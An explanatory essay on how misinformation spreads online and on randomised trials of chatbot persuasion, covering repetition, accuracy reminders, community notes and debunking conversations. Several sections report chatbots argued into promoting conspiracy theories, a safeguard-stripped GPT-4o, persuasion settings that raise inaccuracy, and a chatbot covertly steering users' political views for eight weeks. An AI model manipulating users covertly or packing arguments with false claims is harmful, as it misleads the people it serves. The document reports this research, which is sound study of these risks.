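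### When a claim keeps growing

Whether a claim spreads depends on how many new believers each believer recruits:

*recruits per believer = people each believer tells × share of them who believe it and repeat it*

If the result is above 1, each round of telling produces more believers than the last. If it is below 1, the claim dies out. The table starts with one believer and assumes that each believer repeats the claim once to a new audience.

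| Claim (invented figures) | People each believer tells | Share who believe and repeat it | Recruits per believer | New believers in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, told to many | 200 | 1% | 2 | 1,024 |
| Weaker, told to many | 200 | 0.4% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sound, told to few | 2 | 45% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sound, but nobody repeats it | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Only 1% of the people who hear the claim in the first row believe it, yet it gains more than 2,000 believers in ten rounds. The claim in the last row might convince nearly everyone who hears it, but they don't think it's worth mentioning. A weak claim can therefore gain many followers without being persuasive, as long as it is easy to repeat and reaches large audiences.

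Small differences in willingness to share can also produce large differences in reach. If each believer recruits an average of *R* others, and *R* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *R*) people. A true story with an *R* of 0.5 would reach an average of 2 people. A false story with an *R* 70% higher, at 0.85, would reach 6.7, more than three times as many.

The model leaves out a great deal. Real audiences overlap, and the supply of new hearers runs out. Once half of each believer's 200 hearers have made up their minds, only 100 can still be persuaded. Convincing 1% of them adds just one recruit per believer, so the claim stops growing. Chance also matters early on. Even when believers recruit two people each on average, about one claim in five dies out because the first few believers happen to convince nobody. A claim can also start again elsewhere. *The 5G COVID-19 Digital Wildfire*,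 a study of the rumour linking the virus to phone masts, argues that researchers must look at all of a rumour's cascades together to understand its spread.

*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people often pass on a striking story as gossip, without caring much whether it is true. The number of people who believe a story could therefore be much lower than the number who retweet it.

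The model also leaves out the software that decides which posts people see. X published much of its ranking code in 2023, and Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt it for a simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. The software estimates the probability that a user will like a post, reply to it or react in other ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a reply raised a post's score as much as a 27-point rise in the chance of a like.

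This helps posts that people share without writing anything. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the reactions to tweets linking to unreliable sites and 46% of the reactions to tweets linking to reliable ones. In the simulation, changing the weights helped little or widened the gap, but boosting only posts predicted to get enough replies and quotations reduced the exposure of unreliable sources. X has not tested this on real users, and Li and Gao judged the reliability of the linked site rather than of each claim.

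### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. In a 2010 pooled analysis, the effect was between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

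Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that seeing an invented news headline just once made it seem more accurate when people saw it again, even if it clashed with their politics. Repetition did not make absurd statements such as "The earth is a perfect square" more believable, although a later team that repeated them more often did find a small effect. The effect also fades over time. In a 2021 experiment by Emma Henderson and colleagues, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.7 of a point immediately afterwards, but by only about 0.1 after a month.

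A half-point shift on a seven-point scale is far from a full change of mind. It makes unsure people slightly less unsure, mostly about things they had no opinion on. Repetition probably matters more when someone sees or hears a claim every week for years, but no experiment has lasted that long.

### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

Some people share false stories that they would recognise as false if they stopped to think. In a 2021 experiment, Pennycook and colleagues showed people true and false headlines. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would share it. The first group called true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was willing to share true headlines only 6 points more often than false ones.

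If inattention explains that gap, a reminder about accuracy should reduce it. The same researchers messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable sites and asked them to judge the accuracy of one headline. Over the next day, these users shared slightly more reliable sources on average.

Such reminders have a real but small effect. In 2021 another team repeated an earlier reminder experiment with headlines about Covid and found no effect among the first 701 participants, and only a weak one after enlarging the sample to 1,583. Pennycook and Rand then pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that reminders reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. In the model above, that reduction would lower a claim's recruits per believer from 1.05 to 0.95, enough to stop it, but a claim with 2 recruits per believer would still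 have 1.8 and keep growing.

A reminder can't stop people who share a false story because they believe it or because it embarrasses their opponents. The 10% figure suggests that these people, or others whom a reminder doesn't reach, do much of the sharing.

### Novelty and outrage

Vosoughi and colleagues thought false stories spread partly because they are new. They took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and compared each rumour with a sample of the tweets the user could have seen in the 60 days before. False rumours differed more from what users had already seen. Replies to false rumours contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. The researchers admitted they could not show that novelty causes retweets. Someone who makes up a story can make it as surprising as they like, but the story may also be funnier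 or more flattering to one side.

The evidence on outrage is also mostly correlational. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues reported that political tweets got about 20% more retweets for each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "evil". In 2021 Jason Burton and colleagues often could not reproduce this result on other sets of tweets. They also showed that the same method could make the letters X, Y and Z appear to increase retweets. A pooled analysis by members of the original team still found an effect, but a smaller one.

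According to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, false rumours spread more when their wording was positive, and true ones when it was negative. Compared with true rumours, false ones had about 61% larger cascades for each standard deviation of extra positive wording. This counts against any simple rule that angry language makes lies spread, although a post can be both positive in wording and outraged, as when it cheerfully mocks an enemy.

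### A small number of accounts

Most Twitter users share no false stories. In a 2024 study of 664,391 American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election, Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake-news sites. *An Information Diffusion Approach to Rumor Propagation and Identification on Twitter* (2020) cites a finding that only seven sources accounted for more than half of all exposures to fake news on Twitter in 2016.

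Researchers can't randomly assign people to be heavy sharers, so the best test of their influence is what happens when they leave. Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that people then shared much less misinformation, including those who had followed the banned accounts but stayed on the platform. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the election receded, and the researchers could not separate this from the effect of the bans.

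A few very active people account for most of nearly every kind of online activity. Even on X's own system for correcting posts, the top 10% of contributors write about 58% of the corrections, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). This concentration explains how a false story can seem to be everywhere when few people have chosen to share it, but it doesn't explain why false stories do better than true ones, because corrections are concentrated too.

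### Are people easily persuaded?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that most worries about false stories overestimate how gullible people are. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker, and that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. He argues that false stories spread largely among people who were already inclined to accept them, and often have little effect on what those people do. One of his examples is "Pizzagate", the 2016 rumour that powerful Democrats were abusing children at a Washington pizzeria. Many people told pollsters it was true, but only one man went there with a rifle to free children he believed were captive there. Others left the restaurant a one-star review, which suggests that they did not really think children were being held there.

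The best experiment supporting this view appears in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026). Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to change the feeds of about half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, removing posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Over three months, this cut those volunteers' exposure to such sources through their feeds by about 70%. It had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in the media, political polarisation or any other outcome, even among those who had previously seen the most posts from these sources.

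The same researchers found that such sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. About 23% of users received 80% of the exposure, mostly from sources they had chosen to follow, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, said in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who meet this material "already hold strong, well-formed views" and may seek it out.

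Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) reported similar findings in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. During the 2020 election and the pandemic, they repeatedly asked a group of Americans to judge true and false claims then in the news. Heavier users of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. But time spent on a platform is a crude measure, since one person may spend an hour on recipes while someone else spends it on conspiracy theories.

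Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, sets out the limits of the Meta experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The experiment removed only about three of the roughly 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and it missed any source that fact-checkers had not caught at least twice. Meta was also running 63 emergency measures against false content during the election, so the comparison group's feeds were cleaner than usual. The experiment shows that removing a little of this material for three months doesn't undo people's beliefs, but not whether years of exposure helped to form them.

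In laboratory studies, by contrast, misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs and considerably smaller effects on attitudes, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association. In the second experiment in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people who had read misinformation about climate change put the level of scientific agreement at 63%, against 72% for people who had not. Their belief that the climate is changing barely moved, from 4.32 to 4.20. People evidently accept a new "fact" from a stranger much more easily than they give up a view they care about.

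Accurate posts can change beliefs too. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, report 48 tests in which factual advertisements on Instagram made people who don't follow the news better informed. Perhaps people without strong opinions can be persuaded in either direction, and the Meta experiment didn't show an effect because it included too few of them or too little false content.

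### What would settle the dispute

A claim may convince 1% of the people who hear it because anyone has a 1% chance of being convinced each time they hear it, or because 1% of people were ready to believe it from the start and the rest never would. In both cases, the claim gains believers at the same rate at first.

The difference would appear when people hear the claim many times. If everyone has a 1% chance of being convinced at each hearing, about 39% of people who hear it 50 times would end up convinced (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If only the inclined 1% can ever believe it, the share stays at 1% however often people hear it. Researchers could test this by inventing a harmless claim, recording people's relevant opinions in advance, and randomly varying how often they hear the claim over several months. They would need to measure what people do as well as what they say, for example by letting them bet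 on whether the claim is true.

Existing experiments fall short of that test. Those on repetition mostly use trivia and last a few weeks at most, while those on news feeds vary exposure to a mix of claims that many participants have already heard. For now, Mercier's account fits established political beliefs better, and the repetition experiments are a better guide to claims people have no view on. A claim can also influence people who were already inclined to believe it. For example, a parent who is uneasy about vaccines might not refuse one until after reading a particular story.

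### Crowd-written notes and other remedies

The most widely used new remedy is the crowd-written note. On X, volunteers can propose a Community Note to correct a misleading post, and other volunteers rate the note. X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta introduced a similar system and stopped paying for professional fact-checks in the United States in April 2025. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with X users, crowd-written and expert corrections reduced confidence in false claims by about the same amount.

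Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured how notes affect sharing. They followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which received one. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never got a note themselves. A note cut later reposts by 46% but total reposts by only 12%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

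Most false posts never get a community note. X publishes about 11.5% of the notes that volunteers propose, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift*. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found no notes on 93.1% of the false posts it checked about the 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site debunked, according to Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026).

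If 7% of false posts receive a note and each note prevents 12% of its post's reposts, notes prevent less than 1% of all reposts of false claims. The true figure could be higher if volunteers concentrate on the posts that spread most widely. Faster notes would prevent more reposts, and the information needed to write them often already exists. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), 99.4% of the misleading posts studied had a reply disputing the claim before anyone wrote an official note.

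Notes also don't seem to change how people post after being corrected. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction and compared them with similar uncorrected accounts. On average, corrected users posted as much as before, and as much of it was misleading. The quarter whose earlier posts had been most misleading posted about 10% more after the correction. Since a few accounts do so much of the sharing, this extra posting can offset some of the benefit of correcting individual posts.

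Attempts to prepare users in advance have also disappointed. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports an experiment in which Twitter users saw a short video meant to help them resist manipulation. Afterwards, 0.47% of the links they posted led to unreliable sites, the same share as for users who had not seen the video. An earlier study had found that the video made people better at spotting manipulative posts in a survey, but that result did not replicate. Hiding political leaders' posts worked better. In *The Elite Effect*, a field experiment on X by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), it reduced both belief in misinformation and the sharing of unreliable content.

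## Chatbot persuasion trials: what in an argument changes minds

Social media users mostly choose what they see, so it is hard to tell whether a post changed their minds or matched views they already held. Randomised trials avoid this problem by deciding by chance who hears which argument, so later differences in belief between the groups should come from the argument. Since 2024, many such trials have used chatbots, programs like ChatGPT that hold written conversations. A chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons, and researchers can change one of its instructions while keeping the others the same, which is hard to do with human persuaders.

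### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. They then randomly assigned each person to discuss either the theory or something unrelated with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They had told the model to persuade the first group that their theory was wrong. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

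In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the first group than in the comparison group, and in the second experiment the difference was 12.3 points. Both times, people who argued with the chatbot lost about a fifth of their initial belief. When the researchers questioned participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not measurably recovered. Even people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview became less sure of it, though only by about 6 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

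Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had argued with the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the published data. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which had 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still showed a fall in belief of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who had run the 2014 experiment on vaccine messages, said he and his students had reproduced the results twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy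 theories*.

### Which part of the conversation did the work

The chatbot was polite, fluent, tireless and full of facts, and any of these qualities could explain its success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) therefore removed or changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| Experiment | What happened in the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
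|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot argued with facts and reasons, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Chatbot tried to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Chatbot kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Researchers warned that the chatbot would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Chatbot tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Chatbot argued with facts and reasons, as in 2024 | 14.6 |
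| 2 | Chatbot sent a single message answering the person's reasons | 11.8 |
| 2 | Chatbot discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The comparisons in the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so tone or framing may still matter somewhat. The chatbot without facts also told many more stories and appealed more to empathy. The experiment therefore shows that facts persuaded better than those substitutes, but not what facts add when everything else stays the same.

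People with little trust in AI still became much less sure of their conspiracy theories, so deference to machines does not explain the result. In another experiment, with nearly 1,000 participants, the conversations reduced belief whether people thought they were talking to a human or a machine, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the full conversation. If we read these ratings as probabilities, the odds fell from about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The average participant treated the conversation as evidence against the theory with a likelihood ratio of about 2, the same strength as a blood match when half of all suspects share the blood type. That response is modest if the rebuttal was sound, but too large if the chatbot could have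 argued just as convincingly for the theory.

### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

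The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. In both experiments, people who heard the case for a theory rated the chatbot's arguments stronger than did people who heard the case against it, and were more likely to say the chatbot had told them something new.

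True conclusions had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate claims. The case against a theory then lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, while the case for one raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to support a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it instead.

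But even accurate claims could mislead people. A chatbot can stress suggestive facts, leave out their context and let the hearer draw a false conclusion. Someone promoting the chemtrails theory, for example, could truthfully say that aircraft leave long white trails and that governments have experimented with changing the weather.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for one raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Such caution would slow the spread of a false claim even among people it had half convinced, though nobody in this experiment actually posted anything.

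### Arguments packed with claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether facts also persuade in politics, where people disagree about values. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

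Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for those told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some well-known psychological techniques, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

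Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers tested.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot more specific or more relevant, and these qualities could account for part of the effect. One result in *Just the Facts* suggests that they do. The chatbot that kept its replies short made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, its effect should have fallen by about 2.6 points, but it seems to have risen slightly, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes a fall that large. Opinions on policy may respond differently from belief in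 conspiracy theories, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. Still, adding claims probably helps only while they address the hearer's reasons.

Relevance may also explain why studies disagree about whether conversation matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that answered reasons the person had already given had about four-fifths of the effect of a conversation.

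### More persuasion, less accuracy

In their fact-checks, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate overall, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That would be six or seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation.

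The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, a model made more false claims when researchers told it to make up information than when they told it to use real facts, but it was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones. A human advocate with a long list of points may do the same.

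An argument packed with specific claims feels well supported to listeners, but the effort to include so many may have made each one less reliable. Listeners can rarely check 22 claims in the time it takes to hear them.

### Paid listeners and ordinary audiences

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for money, passed attention checks and read what the chatbot wrote. The 2024 result held up in a sample from a survey company whose respondents are relatively inattentive, where belief fell by 11 points more than in the comparison group. But even those people had to talk with the chatbot, and few people who believe in a conspiracy theory will ask a chatbot to argue them out of it.

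The best test of chatbot persuasion in ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

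The single conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which could be chance, although a broader measure showed a very small effect. Four in ten people in the quiet group never saw the chatbot mention the policy, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economics. The others' views also changed very little, perhaps because a passing remark is a much weaker argument than a conversation about the subject.

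These participants were also paid and knew they were in a study. They might otherwise have spent less time on the chatbot, so the effect outside the study could be even smaller. However, a less subtle company could argue more often and more forcefully, at the risk of annoying its users. Even participants in the quiet group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

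The experiments therefore measure how much an argument persuades people who sit through it. Jurors are in much the same position as these paid participants, because they have to hear the prosecutor's argument. The large effects are a poor guide to how much a headline would sway a voter who glimpses it while scrolling through social media.

### When you cannot refute an argument

A friend of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained that many people lack the skill of accepting a conclusion once somebody has proved it to them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019), Alexander replies that this skill would be a disaster for most people. He thinks he could out-argue an average uneducated person on most subjects, whether or not he was right, and that experts and cranks could do the same to him on their own subjects.

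His example is Immanuel Velikovsky, whose book *Ages in Chaos* claimed that historians had misdated ancient Egypt by centuries. Alexander read it when he was young and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed sides several more times. He stopped after reading other unorthodox historians. Several seemed almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to accept what professional archaeologists say, even when a new theory makes sense to him.

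In psychology, learned helplessness is when animals or people stop trying to escape something unpleasant because earlier attempts failed. In Alexander's "epistemic" version, he has stopped trying to judge certain arguments because he has judged wrongly before.

Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose your only evidence for a claim is that somebody's argument for it convinced you. The table uses invented figures to show how much this should change your confidence in a claim you first thought 1% likely.

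| Who convinced you | Chance of convincing you if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Your 1% should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend with no talent for argument | 60% | 3% | 20 | 17% |
| A good salesman | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| A champion debater | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1% |

The debater is the most convincing of the three but provides no evidence. If you know she could have argued the opposite side just as convincingly, you learn only which side she took from hearing her case.

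The ratio also depends on the subject. Nobody can write a correct proof that 7 is an even number, so a proof you can check line by line is excellent evidence even when it comes from a champion debater. In ancient history, a few inscriptions may fit many stories, and someone who doesn't know the other evidence can't tell which of those stories it rules out.

The chatbot experiments allow a rough estimate of the ratio. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the cases for and against a theory changed people's beliefs by almost the same amount on average, so a small shift was almost no guide to who was right. But 16% of the people who heard the case against, which was usually the true side, moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for. If a chatbot is equally likely to take either side, someone it moves that far should think it about 70% likely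 that the chatbot is right, which falls short of the standard of proof in a criminal court.

Skilled advocacy is also becoming easier to get. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. Once anyone can get an expert argument for any position, the existence of such an argument is very weak evidence that the position is true.

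### The danger of never changing your mind

Someone who follows Alexander's rule keeps whatever belief he started with, even if it is false. Suppose a man is 95% sure of a false theory and hears three sound, independent objections, each five times as likely to arise if the theory is false than if it is true. If he gives them full weight, his confidence should fall to about 13%. If he dismisses each one as clever talk, it stays at 95%. The believers in the 2024 experiments could become less sure only because they let an argument affect them.

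Alexander would answer that he falls back on archaeologists, who have spent careers testing one another's arguments, and not on whatever he happens to think. He also limits the rule to subjects he knows little about and where misleading arguments are common, and trusts his own reasoning on most others. The rule is reasonable for ancient Egypt. It works less well for people who have chosen the wrong experts, and a devoted follower of Velikovsky could use it to ignore the archaeologists. Archaeologists themselves can't follow it either, because somebody has to examine new arguments on their merits or the experts' mistakes will never be found.

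A person who is neither an expert nor willing to ignore every argument can try to make a convincing argument more informative by hearing the other side before deciding. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues arranged this for everyone whom a chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory. They told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, these people then believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. The correction had unfair advantages, since it came last and participants knew which side the researchers considered accurate. Hearing both sides of the argument over Velikovsky did not help Alexander while he agreed with whichever author he had read last. Courts reduce this problem by letting each side question the other's witnesses, so that the jury sees which claims hold up under questioning.

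Another way is to check a few claims, chosen at random so that the speaker can't steer you to the solid ones. About 23% of the checkable claims that the ordinary version of GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 4.5% of those it made against them. If false claims are spread evenly, someone who checks five has a 73% chance of finding at least one false claim in the case for a theory and a 21% chance in the case against. Finding one therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of the chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory. But when the researchers told the chatbot to stick to accurate claims, the false shares were 5.9% and 4.0%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Spot checks are also much better for finding invented claims than for finding what an argument has left out, which usually takes an opponent or an expert.

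The last option is to rely on people with a record of accuracy, especially those who refuse to argue for things they think are false. The fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues included models that differed greatly in this respect. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in 97% of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in only 21%. If both would always agree to argue for a true claim, GPT-5.2 is almost five times as likely to argue for a claim if it is true as if it is false, while hearing Claude Opus 4.6 argue for it is almost no evidence. For the same reason, a witness who has often declined to support the side paying her deserves more belief than one who never has.

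A person's track record is a guide to their reliability only on the kind of question where they earned it. At Sally Clark's trial, Sir Roy Meadow's knowledge of children's medicine did not make him a reliable judge of whether he could validly multiply the chances of two cot deaths together.
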